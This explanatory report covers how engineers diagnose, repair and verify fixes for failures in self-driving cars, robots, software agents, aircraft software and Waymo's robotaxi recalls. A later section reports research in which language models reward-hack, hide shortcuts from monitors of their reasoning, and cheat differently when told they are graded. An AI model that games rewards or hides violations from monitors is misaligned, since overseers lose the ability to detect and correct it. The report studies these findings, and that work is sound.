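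Changing a setting can prevent an accident even if the setting isn't the fault. In another case, LAV stopped for the wrong traffic light, and ROCAS prevented this by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A car with that setting might drive through a real red light if the network was only 80% sure of it. The fault seems more likely to be in the network. Feng and colleagues checked the new settings on 200 further cases, and the new settings all did better than the originals, but those cases were slight variations on the original accidents. They say a person still has to work out why the accident happened. If the driving software is a single large neural network, ROCAS can find the trigger but not the fault.

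Other researchers use the same logic for narrower questions. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) describes removing each object from a simulated scene in turn and measuring how much the car's driving changes. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) looks for the smallest set of elements that must change for a failing run to end differently. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) traces a driving violation to a single message between modules, and reports perfect accuracy on a set of real bugs. However, removing an object can have side effects. If one car was holding up another, removing it lets the second car arrive earlier, so the taxi faces a different situation.

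After a real crash, investigators may have only a recording. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) examines whether a learned model can use such a recording to predict what the car's camera would have shown if the car had, say, braked earlier. This could help settle who was liable, but the answer would be only as reliable as the model's predictions of how other road users would have reacted.

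### What debugging research has neglected

Shaw and colleagues screened the 2,000 most relevant search results and found only 15 papers, published from January 2015 to February 2025, on debugging self-driving systems. They divide debugging into simplifying the failing scenario, locating the fault, explaining how it led to the failure, and repairing it. Most of the papers are about locating the fault, typically while the system is still in development.

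Researchers have paid less attention to failures after release, and few companies have taken part in the research. Even ROCAS, which the study counts as a method for use after release, has been tested only on simulated accidents, partly because companies do not share their real accident data.

No tool in the study can automatically find the lines of code responsible for a failure. For ordinary software, programmers often compare the code that runs in failing tests with the code that runs in passing ones. This doesn't work well for a self-driving car, because most of its modules run in every test, often thousands of times. The fault may also span many lines. In an earlier survey of bugs, cited by Shaw and colleagues, Joshua Garcia and colleagues found that a repair changed 104 lines on average.

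The leading tools are also built on the assumption that each failure has one cause. Suppose the hospital's software update had contained a second bug that made robots ignore trolleys. Restoring the old software would leave the problem with the sun, and blocking the sunlight would leave the new bug. Engineers who tested one change at a time would still see collisions and might wrongly rule out both causes. The collisions would stop only if they made both changes together.

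### Replaying a software agent's decisions

Software agents can be much easier to replay than cars, because a computer can restore their surroundings exactly. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used this to test how well language models diagnose the failures of other language models. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they paid refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records.

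When an agent failed a task, a second model read the whole record, 66 steps on average, and chose one step and a better action for it. The researchers restored the state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue. They did this five times. Since the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, they also replayed its original action five times, as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

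$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\text{successes after the new action}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes after the original action}}{5}.$$

If the agent succeeds four times after the new action and once after the original one, the diagnosis scores 60 percentage points.

On 62 failures, the best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points, and there were five failures that no model could repair. The differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably.

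Earlier tests compared a model's answer with a label, usually a person's judgment of which step was decisive. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that, on such tests, always blaming the last step agrees with the label 67–96% of the time. This shortcut is less effective under replay, where forcing a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

When corrections are scored by replaying the failed run, a correction can score well because it makes the run succeed, even if it doesn't fix the original mistake. Suppose an agent reads an outdated refund policy at step 10 and pays the wrong amount at step 60. Correcting the payment could earn full marks, although the agent would probably rely on the outdated policy again next time.

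### Language models as investigators

Volvo's truck incidents are harder, because the investigators have only a brief report and a recording of several gigabytes, and they can't replay the incident. In November 2026, Seegers and colleagues reported on a team of language-model agents that investigates these incidents. Conventional software first extracts a timeline from the recording. Four agents then look for causes separately, using different methods, such as tracing the code or working backwards from the symptom. If the reporter has a theory, a fifth agent checks it, and the other four are not given it. The system merges similar explanations and ranks them, giving extra weight to any that several agents reached independently.

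The researchers tested it on 12 past incidents, giving the agents the code from before the repair. They compared it with a single agent that used the same model and tools.

| | Team of agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty module among the top three answers | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Faulty file among the top three answers | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Faulty function among the top three answers | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
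| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

With only 12 incidents, a difference of two could easily be luck. The extra cost hardly matters, since $8.69 pays for about five minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

Two Volvo engineers who had seen the actual repairs then judged the team's explanations. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in 9 cases, and the other did so in only 4. The second engineer accepted nothing that the first had rejected, so much of this gap came from a difference in strictness. Asking only one of them would have given a misleadingly precise answer.

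In three cases, the agents named a file or module that the repair had changed, but neither engineer accepted their account of how it caused the failure. In another case, the agents named none of the 17 files in the repair, yet both engineers accepted the top explanation.

In one misdiagnosed failure, a truck that was supposed to keep away from a drop at the edge of a ramp stopped at the edge and, in some repeat runs, drove onto it. The software looked for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, so when the truck briefly exceeded its speed limit, the search switched off and the truck did not detect the edge. The person who reported the failure had noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's explanations followed this theory. In the team, one agent that had not seen the theory found the real cause, but the system ranked that explanation third,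 partly because no other agent had reached it.

Agreement between the agents is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all run on the same model and may make the same mistakes, just as separately written programs can fail together. Ignoring the reporter would not have been good either. In another case, only the agent that checked the reporter's theory produced the explanation that both engineers gave full marks.

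Seegers and colleagues did not measure whether engineers find causes faster with the agents' help. This is probably the most important question for a fleet operator, because diagnosis takes up part of the repair window. Good measurements seem to be rare. The 12-hour comparison for ROCAS measures computing time. The study of 15 papers cites older work by Chris Parnin and Alessandro Orso, who found that ranking suspicious code does not always shorten repairs. Cruise must have diagnosed its articulated-bus fault in under two days, because it had installed the new software by then, but a crash with a city bus gets more attention than most failures.

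### Sorting thousands of failures

A large fleet can produce far more failures than anybody could investigate one at a time. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a way to sort them automatically, without defining the groups beforehand. For each failure, software keeps the images in which something changes, and a model that processes images and text writes a short explanation. A language model then sorts the explanations into groups several times, using different instructions, and merges the results into one list of failure modes.

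The method was tested on kitchen robot failures that experts had already labelled. Its automatic explanations agreed with the experts in 76% of simulated failures, but in only 57% of real ones. The list of failure modes still covered all eight of the experts' categories. A language model judged these matches, so the figures are approximate. The list can be right even when many individual explanations are wrong, but an engineer who reads only one explanation may get a wrong one that sounds plausible.

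There is some evidence that the groups are useful. For an indoor robot that often hit things, they included thin protruding objects and featureless walls. Training the robot on 40,000 extra examples from places with these features cut its failure rate from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% for the same number of examples from everywhere.

However, failures that look alike have similar triggers but may come from different faults. A group called "rear-end collisions" could contain a dozen faults. Conversely, the hospital robots' collisions in bright sun, with glass doors and with steel cabinets would probably go into three groups, although the same line of reasoning in the software causes them all. Engineers should replay a few failures from each group before they decide what the group has in common.

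### Learning from very few failures

Some failures are too rare to sort into groups and too large to reproduce. In late December 2022, Southwest Airlines cancelled more than 16,000 flights in ten days, affecting over two million passengers. In *Rare Event Modeling with Self-Regularized Normalizing Flows*, Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a method called calibrated normalizing flows to infer what happened from a few days of data.

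The method starts with hidden causes, $z$, which are quantities that affect the outcome but are missing from the data. For an airline, these include how long planes wait for de-icing and how many planes each airport has in the morning. The flight schedule, $y$, and the actual departure and arrival times, $x$, are public. A simulator of the network gives the probability of any set of flight times for given hidden causes. The aim is to work backwards to $q(z)$, a probability distribution over the hidden causes that could explain the disrupted days.

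A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution such as $q(z)$, and can also calculate the probability of each sample. Training adjusts the network to make this score as high as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log p(x, z; y) - \log q(z)\right].$$

The first term is high when the hidden causes are plausible in themselves and would produce the observed flight times. The second rewards the network for keeping a range of explanations instead of only one.

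With only four disrupted days to learn from, a flexible network will also learn details that were coincidental. If a burst tyre delayed one plane in Phoenix, the network may treat trouble in Phoenix as part of the crisis. The usual remedy is to pull the answer towards what the network learned from normal days, but somebody has to choose a pull strong enough to have an effect without making the disrupted days look normal.

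Dawson and colleagues instead draw five random subsets of the failure data, with repeats allowed. With four days of data, for example, a subset might contain the first day twice and the third and fourth days once each. Each day has a $(3/4)^4$, or 32%, chance of being missing from a given subset, so the day with the burst tyre will probably be missing from one or two of the five. The method penalises the network for giving different answers for different subsets, which makes it less likely to rely on details that only some of them contain.

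A single network learns from all five subsets and from the normal days. A label of five numbers identifies which group the data comes from: (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for normal days, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for the first subset, and so on. The plentiful normal data therefore also shapes the network's output for the failures.

The last part is calibration. The method looks for the label, $c$, that best explains all the failure data together, starting from 0.2 in each position. Only five numbers can change in this step, so there is little room to fit noise. In practice, training alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting the label. The whole quantity to minimise is

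$$-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathcal{L}_{\text{subset } i} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{all failures}}(c) + \beta\sum_{i \neq j} D(q_i, q_j),$$

where $D$ measures how much the answers for two subsets differ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance between the answers for normal and disrupted days can never exceed $L\lVert c\rVert$, where $\lVert c\rVert$ is the length of the label and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the network's output can change with it. So the label controls how far the failures may depart from normal, and the data choose the label.

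The method scored best in a test on a drone with a disabled control surface. After training on ten normal flights and one failed flight, it scored 7.55 on another failed flight, compared with 6.65 for averaging five separate networks and at most 3.26 for pulling the answer towards normal. For the airline, it scored −2.11 against −2.23 for each of the other two methods, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs. When Dawson and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, they found that the random subsets provided most of the benefit. Removing the calibration made little difference, even though the method is named after it.

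### What happened to Southwest's planes

The airline test used Southwest's four busiest airports. The researchers trained the network on 9 normal and 4 disrupted days and tested it on 4 other disrupted days. The main analysis used the ten busiest airports and the first four days of the crisis, before Southwest began cancelling flights in advance to reset its operations. At that size, the model has about 140 hidden causes.

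As expected, planes took longer to get on and off the runways at Denver, Chicago Midway and Dallas, which had severe cold, but not at Las Vegas, which didn't. The method found nothing unusual about where the planes were on the first morning, but over the next three days it inferred a growing morning shortage of aircraft at Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix.

Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but they could still have run short of planes because of the cold elsewhere. Southwest's planes usually visit several airports in a day, and nearly half of those bound for Las Vegas or Phoenix passed through Denver or Midway first. Planes stuck in the cold would have been missing at later stops, where flights then had to wait or be cancelled. The next morning would have started with even fewer planes in the right places.

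This mechanism is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it. The pilots' association put more emphasis on poor crew management, and the model doesn't include crews. In the model, a flight is more likely to be cancelled when an airport has too few planes for its departures. If Southwest cancelled a flight because the pilots were in the wrong city, the model could account for it only through a shortage of planes or a higher general rate of cancellations. Some of the plane shortages inferred with the model may therefore have been shortages of pilots.

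The method also does not estimate the probability of another such crisis, as Dawson and colleagues acknowledge. It describes the state of the network on days when it failed, but not how often such days occur.

Researchers could test the mechanism inside the model by giving Denver and Midway their normal delays, changing nothing else, and checking whether the shortages elsewhere disappear. Testing it in reality would require Southwest's records of where its planes and crews were each morning, and the aircraft positions are not public.

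## Repairing a failure and checking that the repair works

Once engineers know the cause of a failure, they usually have several ways to repair it. The table compares five possible repairs for the hospital robot that hit a trolley in low sun, with rough guesses at how long each would take.

| Repair | Time needed | What else it would prevent | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the operating domain: keep robots out of that corridor on sunny afternoons | Minutes | Nothing | Linen arrives late |
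| Return to the earlier software | Hours | Nothing, because the earlier software has the same fault | The hospital loses the update's improvements |
| Add a rule: treat missing readings as obstacles | Days | Collisions with glass doors and steel cabinets | Robots stop at harmless patches of missing readings |
| Retrain the software on dazzled images | Weeks | Perhaps collisions in other difficult light | Unrelated behaviour may change |
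| Redesign the robot with a second kind of sensor | Months | Most collisions with things the camera can't see | Higher cost, and another part that can break |

The quick repairs prevent only a narrow range of failures, so it makes sense to use more than one repair. The hospital could close the corridor to robots this afternoon, install the new rule next week and decide about the sensor next year.

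Returning to an earlier version works best when an update introduced the fault, as happened with the Airbus A320. On 30 October 2025, the nose of a JetBlue A320 dropped without a command while the autopilot was on. Airbus (2025) found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, attributed the weakness to a software update to one of the onboard computers and issued an emergency directive on 28 November.

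About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. According to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?*, restoring the earlier software took about three hours per aircraft, although ch-aviation understood that some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus had fewer than 100 aircraft left to modify. Nearly all of the roughly month-long repair window passed before the directive, and the repair itself took about three days.

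The withdrawn software was itself a safety improvement, meant to reduce the risk of losing control in flight, so going back to the earlier version gave up some protection against one danger to remove another. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor asked how new software could solve a problem with radiation, which typically flips bits at random. Another suggested that a condition in the newer code might be more sensitive to such flips than the older code. A large part of this repair's appeal is that an airline can restore the earlier version without settling this question first.

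Retraining has the least predictable side effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two experiments with language models. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating. It then cheated on other graded tasks, but on everything else it behaved normally unless they told it that it would be graded. Both experiments taught bad behaviour on purpose, but a repair by retraining also teaches a narrow lesson and relies on that lesson spreading to the right situations and no others.

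### Searching for failures and repairs together

It may be hard to see which change would repair a failure in a complicated system. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, present an algorithm that uses a simulator to search for likely failures and for a design that withstands them.

The algorithm separates the design parameters, $x$, which engineers can change, from the outside conditions, $y$, which they can't. For a group of drones, $x$ might be the planned flight paths and $y$ might be the wind. The simulator runs the design in those conditions, and $J(x,y)$ measures how badly the run went.

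For a given design, the algorithm draws failures from the distribution

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{J(x,y)},$$

where $p_0(y)$ is how probable the conditions are in reality and $\propto$ means "proportional to". Suppose a taxi meets a dry road 90% of the time, a wet road 9.9% of the time and an oily road 0.1% of the time, with costs of 0, 3 and 7. Multiplying each probability by $e^J$ and rescaling gives 23% dry, 50% wet and 28% oily (with rounding). The oily road now gets plenty of attention, but the more common wet road still gets more.

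The choice of units affects the sample because the cost is in the exponent. If the engineers doubled every cost, the oily road would make up 97% of the sample.

To repair the failures $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the algorithm draws designs from a second distribution,

$$p(x \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \propto p_0(x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(x,y_i)\right).$$

Here $p_0(x)$ describes which designs are acceptable before the search starts, so an impossible design gets a probability of almost zero. If two designs are equally acceptable but one has an average cost 2 units lower, that one is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to be drawn.

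The search then alternates between the two distributions:

1. Draw a few designs and a few sets of outside conditions at random, typically five or ten of each.
2. Change the designs so that they do better against the current failures.
3. Take the best design and change the outside conditions to find likely failures of that design.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually 50 or 100 times, and keep the best design along with the latest failures.

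Repair must alternate with a new search for failures, because a repair makes the old failures out of date. Suppose some robots are searching an area for others that are hiding. If the searchers change their routes to cover every known hiding place, they may stop watching a corner. Testing the new routes against only the old hiding places would give a perfect score and miss that corner.

In steps 2 and 3, the algorithm makes many small random changes. It keeps every change that raises the probability under the relevant distribution, and about half of the changes that halve it. Accepting some changes that lower the probability lets the search leave one group of failures and find another.

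The faster version uses gradients. If the simulator is differentiable, meaning that software can calculate how a small change in any input would change the cost, the algorithm can move in a promising direction before adding noise:

$$y_{\text{new}} = y + \tau\,\nabla_y \log p(y \mid x) + \text{noise}.$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the step size. A final check accepts or rejects each move so that the samples still follow the intended distribution.

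Dawson and Fan prove that, if the cost is smooth enough, the number of steps in each round grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. This is encouraging for large problems, but the full bound also contains the factor $e^{40LR^2}$, where $L$ limits how sharply the cost can curve and $R$ is the size of the region where the proof can't rely on the shape of $p_0$. Even if $LR^2$ is 1, this factor is about $2 \times 10^{17}$, so the experiments are a better guide to how long the search takes.

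### What the search repaired

Dawson and Fan tried the algorithm on five kinds of system.

| System | Design parameters | Outside conditions | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 drones in formation | Flight paths | Wind and radio strength | The radio network splits |
| Power grid with 14 or 57 nodes | Generator and load settings | Which power lines are working | Voltage or power goes outside its limits |
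| 6 or 12 searching robots | Search routes | Routes of 10 or 20 hiding robots | A hiding robot escapes |
| F-16 fighter's ground-avoidance controller | About 1,800 numbers, mostly in a neural network | Starting height, angles and rotation | The aircraft hits the ground |
| Robot arm that pushes objects aside | About 1,200 numbers in a neural network | The object's size, weight and friction, and measurement errors | The object falls over or doesn't move |

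This kind of repair can build on an existing design, as it did for the F-16. The published controller could not keep the aircraft safe for every starting condition, so Dawson and Fan added a neural network that is active only below a certain altitude. They used the search to set both that altitude and the network's parameters.

Compared with searching without gradients, the gradient version found designs with up to 10 times lower cost and needed up to 50% fewer iterations. The better designs are the main benefit, because calculating gradients typically makes each simulation take two to three times as long, so halving the number of iterations doesn't save computing time by itself.

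Dawson and Fan's most useful experiment for judging a repair compared each method's predictions with 100,000 random cases. They gave two competing methods the same number of simulator runs. One improved the design against randomly chosen conditions. The other, like Dawson and Fan's own, alternated between designs and failures, but it always moved directly towards the nearest bad case.

On the drone and power-grid problems, the results of both rival methods indicated that the final design had repaired every predicted failure, but the design still performed badly in many of the 100,000 random cases. Each method tracked only five predicted failures for the drones and ten for the grid, and the rivals' lists missed the worst conditions. Only Dawson and Fan's method, with or without gradients, predicted the worst results accurately.

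Dawson and Fan's power grid designs cost more to run in good conditions, because cheap power trades off against the ability to cope with broken lines. Designing against random conditions also sometimes gave a lower average cost than their method. They suggest including ordinary cases alongside the failures during repair, which seems sensible for any system that mostly runs in ordinary conditions.

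A check against 100,000 random cases works only when simulations take little compute and failures are fairly common. By the rule of three, even if all the cases passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 33,000. For a taxi that crashes much less often than that, the engineers would need a method such as importance sampling to check the repair.

### Repairing a car that drives by camera

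The successor to this algorithm handles systems that act on camera images. For *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) wrote a simulator that can calculate how a small change in the scene would alter the image, the steering and finally the cost.

RADIUM also changes the two distributions. It sets a threshold for what counts as a failure, and severity beyond that threshold multiplies a failure's weight by at most 2.7. In the taxi example, the cost of 7 multiplied the weight of the oily road by about 1,100. RADIUM's limit stops a few extreme and improbable failures from dominating the search. Its search for repairs favors designs close to the original, which should reduce side effects.

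The researchers tested a repair to driving software in simulation and on a real one-tenth-scale race car with a depth camera. In simulation, the original software failed in 44 of 1,000 random trials and the repaired version failed in 6. On the real car, the original failed in 5 of 20 trials and the repaired version in 1 of 20.

Dawson and colleagues describe this as a fivefold improvement in safety, but 20 trials are very few. If the repair had made no difference, chance would have produced a split of the six failures at least this favourable to it about 9% of the time. The simulator also underestimated the original software's failure rate, which was 4.4% in simulation and 25% on the real car, but it led to a repair that seems to have worked on the car.

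In the simulated version of this task, where the car was supposed to overtake two other vehicles, the repair also made it less aggressive, so it avoided a risky overtaking manoeuvre. A safe driver might do the same. But a taxi can reduce its crash rate by attempting less, so engineers should measure how often it completes its task as well as how often it crashes.

Both versions of the algorithm can repair only failures that the simulator can produce. Dawson and colleagues give loose cables and lost data packets as examples of failures that their simulator would miss. The fast version also needs a differentiable simulator. The researchers had to write their own because popular driving simulators such as CARLA don't provide the necessary gradients.

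The search also depends on knowing how probable the outside conditions are. In the power-grid test, each line had a 5% chance of being out of service, independently of the others. On the grid with 80 lines, four are out on average, and all 80 are in service at once less than 2% of the time. This is a harsh test, but it doesn't predict what would happen to a real grid, where a single storm can bring down several lines together.

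Another limit is that the search can adjust only the parameters that engineers include in $x$. If the hospital robot has no sensor that can detect glass, no combination of software settings will let it detect a glass door, and somebody has to recognise that the robot needs a redesign.

### Replaying, varying and releasing

The first check on a repair is to replay the original failure, as the hospital's engineers did. The replay has to be closed-loop because the repaired robot slows down, so it sees different images from those in the recording.

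Next, the engineers vary the conditions of the failure to check that the repair doesn't work only in the recorded case. They can move the trolley, change the height of the sun and the robot's speed, or replace the trolley with a glass door. If they retrain the software, they should keep some of these variations out of the training data, because otherwise it may just memorize the test cases.

Engineers also need to rerun the old tests to look for side effects. They should look at every test whose result changed, because comparing only the totals can be misleading. Suppose the old software fails 50 of 10,000 tests and the new software fails 45. The repair might have fixed five failures and changed nothing else, or it might have fixed 45 and caused 40 new ones, which would be much more worrying.

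Releasing the repair to a few machines first limits the damage if the tests missed something. Running the new software on 5 of the hospital's 50 robots for a week gives 35 robot-days of experience. A side effect that strands one robot in ten each day would almost certainly appear in that time (the chance of missing it is 2.5%). One that strands a robot once in 1,000 robot-days would probably go unnoticed.

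Meanwhile, the other 45 robots still have the original fault. Keeping them out of sunny corridors until they get the repair would reduce the risk. When the danger is serious and the repair is well understood, waiting may be riskier than repairing every unit immediately. The A320 directive, for example, required the modification before each affected aircraft's next passenger flight.

### Counting failures after a repair

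Suppose a fleet of delivery robots averaged 1.5 collisions a week of one particular kind before a repair. If the repair leaves a fraction $f$ of the old rate, the expected number of these collisions in the next $t$ weeks is $1.5ft$. By the rule of three, a period without any collisions rules out that rate with 95% confidence if the expected number is at least 3, which takes $t = 2/f$ weeks. After four weeks without a collision, the engineers can be 95% confident that the rate has at least halved. They need 20 weeks without one to be equally confident that it has fallen by at least 90%.

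| Reduction shown with 95% confidence | Weeks without a collision |
|---|---|
| Any reduction | 2 |
| At least 50% | 4 |
| At least 75% | 8 |
| At least 90% | 20 |
| At least 99% | 200 |

This calculation assumes equal exposure before and after the repair. If only a tenth of the fleet has the new software, the engineers must wait 40 weeks instead of four to show that the rate has halved. If the fleet doubles in size, two weeks are enough.

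The number of weeks in operation can also be a poor measure of how often the robots faced the conditions that caused the failure. Four weeks without a collision from mid-November would be no evidence that the hospital's repair works, because the sun doesn't line up with the corridor then, so the collision could not have happened even with the old software. The engineers should count how many times a robot encountered a large patch of missing readings, and how often it stopped in time.

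The old rate of 1.5 a week is usually an estimate too. Suppose it comes from six collisions in four weeks, and the next four weeks have none. If the true rate had only halved, each of the six collisions would have had a two-thirds chance of falling in the first period. The chance that all six did is

$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^6 = 8.8\%.$$

The engineers can therefore be only 91% confident that the rate has at least halved. They need a little more than five weeks without a failure to reach 95%.

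Engineers also tend to repair whatever has just gone wrong several times, which makes repairs look more effective than they are. If 100 failure modes each occur once every two weeks on average, about nine of them will occur at least twice in any given week. If engineers repair those nine and estimate their original rates from that week alone, the rates will seem to fall by more than three-quarters afterwards, even if the repairs do nothing. Engineers can avoid this error by estimating the original rates from a longer period or by leaving out the week that prompted the repair.

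### Faults too rare to be worth repairing singly

A completely successful repair may still achieve very little if the fault it removes rarely causes problems. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM studied how often individual software faults caused problems for customers. He found that about a third of the faults would each do so only about once in 5,000 years of use.

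Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs comes from removing a fairly small number of faults that cause frequent problems, and that users find these faults early. Once a program had been in use for hundreds of months in total, a typical customer would do better to install repairs for most of the remaining faults only after those faults caused trouble.

One reason to delay a repair is that it can introduce new faults. Suppose a repair removes a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years, but has a 1% chance of introducing one that causes a failure every ten years. On average, the repair prevents 0.0002 failures a year and adds 0.001, so customers who install it can expect more failures than before.

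The same arithmetic can favour repair in a large fleet. Among 4,000 taxis running around the clock, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of driving would cause a failure about every 15 months. If that failure could kill somebody, the fault is worth repairing, as long as thorough tests make a new fault unlikely. Adams's argument is about how many failures a repair prevents and doesn't account for how severe they are.

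It does suggest which faults matter most after a long period of testing. Faults that occur much more often than once in the whole period have probably appeared already, and much rarer ones contribute little individually. The largest remaining contribution comes from faults that would occur about once in that period. If there were $N$ faults to begin with, and engineers perfectly repaired every one that appeared during $T$ miles, the expected failure rate afterwards is at most

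$$\frac{N}{eT},$$

where $e$ is about 2.72. With 1,000 faults and a billion miles, that means no more than one failure every 2.7 million miles on average, however the fault rates vary. With 100,000 faults, the limit is one every 27,000 miles, which is far too weak to be useful.

### Repairs that hide the symptom

Engineers can also mistake a change in what they observe for a change in what the system does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes Google's approach to the safety of its latest AI model. Google had examined a small training run in which it accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly.

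The penalty was less successful than it first appeared. Open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by counting related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Shortcuts apparently also became more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports a 26% increase in features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts. If these features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

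In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The training run was not part of any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

A model may learn to leave things out of its reasoning even when training penalises only its final answers. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports small experiments that applied this kind of penalty. When the penalty was for admitting to a form of cheating, the models stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning as well.

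In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) explains why training can have this effect. Suppose a model gains 10 extra points by taking a shortcut and loses 40 points if a monitor detects it. With a 50% chance of detection, the model loses an average of 10 points per shortcut, so training discourages shortcuts. If the model learns to hide them and the chance of detection falls to 10%, it gains an average of 6 points per shortcut, so training encourages them. Even if the penalty is doubled to 80 points, the model still gains an average of 2 points.

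Baum argues that more training can therefore make a model less safe, and that better monitors reduce the problem but don't remove it. The risk depends on whether hiding a violation is easier to learn than avoiding it. A taxi that learns in a simulator not to hit buses should have almost no way to hide a collision, because the simulator records every one. But hiding a violation may be easier than avoiding it for a software agent that can describe its work misleadingly.

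Engineers can reduce this risk by checking a repair with a measurement that was not used to make it. Google follows a version of this rule. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes the company's statement that it avoids training directly against its monitors so that they remain useful for detecting bad behaviour.

The same mistake is possible with much simpler machines. Suppose the hospital counted collisions by the jolts that the robots' motion sensors record, and its engineers retrained the robots to produce fewer jolts. The robots might learn to approach trolleys slowly and push them gently along the corridor. The recorded collisions would disappear, but the robots would still be moving the nurses' trolleys out of place.

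## Three robotaxi recalls as tests of fast repair

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Waymo decided on three recalls between December 2025 and June 2026, after its cars drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into freeway construction zones. Waymo owns all the cars, so it didn't have to wait for customers to bring them to a garage for repair.

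| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First incident in Waymo's filing | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Interim restriction on driving | None | 20 April | After 20 April, and again on 19 May |
| New software in every car | 17 November | Still in development in May | 29 June |
| Decision to recall | 2 December | 24 April | 8 June |
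| Cars in the recall | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Similar incidents afterwards | From about 1 December | Apparently in May | 5 November |

### A car that moved to get out of the way

Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on past the flashing red lights and extended stop sign.

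This resembles the earlier example of a taxi that must stay put but must also never hold up an ambulance. Waymo's engineers had written both rules, and the cars had apparently balanced them well enough until a change to another part of the software disrupted this.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. All the cars had the repair by 17 November, so if it worked, the repair window was 56 days from the first known case. Waymo took 38 days to notice the pattern, find the cause, write new code and decide to release it outside the normal schedule. It began releasing the repair six days later and took another 12 days to reach every car. Cruise updated its 300 cars within two days of the crash with the articulated bus.

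Waymo's own monitoring detected the case on 22 September, though the company linked it to this fault only later. On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta drove round the front of a stopped school bus, close to children getting off. A video spread online, and a media report about the incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

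Most of the evidence came from Austin, where all 519 school buses have cameras that record passing cars. The school district's police discovered the problem with Waymo when they reviewed the footage, Assistant Chief Travis Pickford said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The bus drivers had not reported it. On 29 October, the district wrote to Waymo about 12 violations. Waymo decided to release its repair the next day, although its engineers had already found the cause.

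Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo knew about the violations because it paid each ticket on time. But in its October letter, the district also asked for $2,100 in outstanding fines, so Waymo may not have paid every ticket on time. In Atlanta, where the schools knew of six cases by December, the reports depended on somebody seeing the car. Earlier failures may have gone unseen, so a repair window that starts with the first known failure may be too short.

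### Different causes behind the same ticket

By 20 November, Austin had recorded 19 violations since the first week of the school year. Waymo attributed only 12 tickets to the fault it had repaired, so at least seven of the 19 had another cause or one that Waymo had not established. The videos also suggest other causes. In some of them, a car passed the first of the bus's two stop signs and then halted abruptly beside the bus, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, which doesn't look like a car that waited and then tried to make way. In the Atlanta case, Waymo said that its car was leaving a driveway and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there.

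The violations continued after the repair. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin had issued its 20th ticket by 1 December. On 19 December, a Waymo slowed but did not stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

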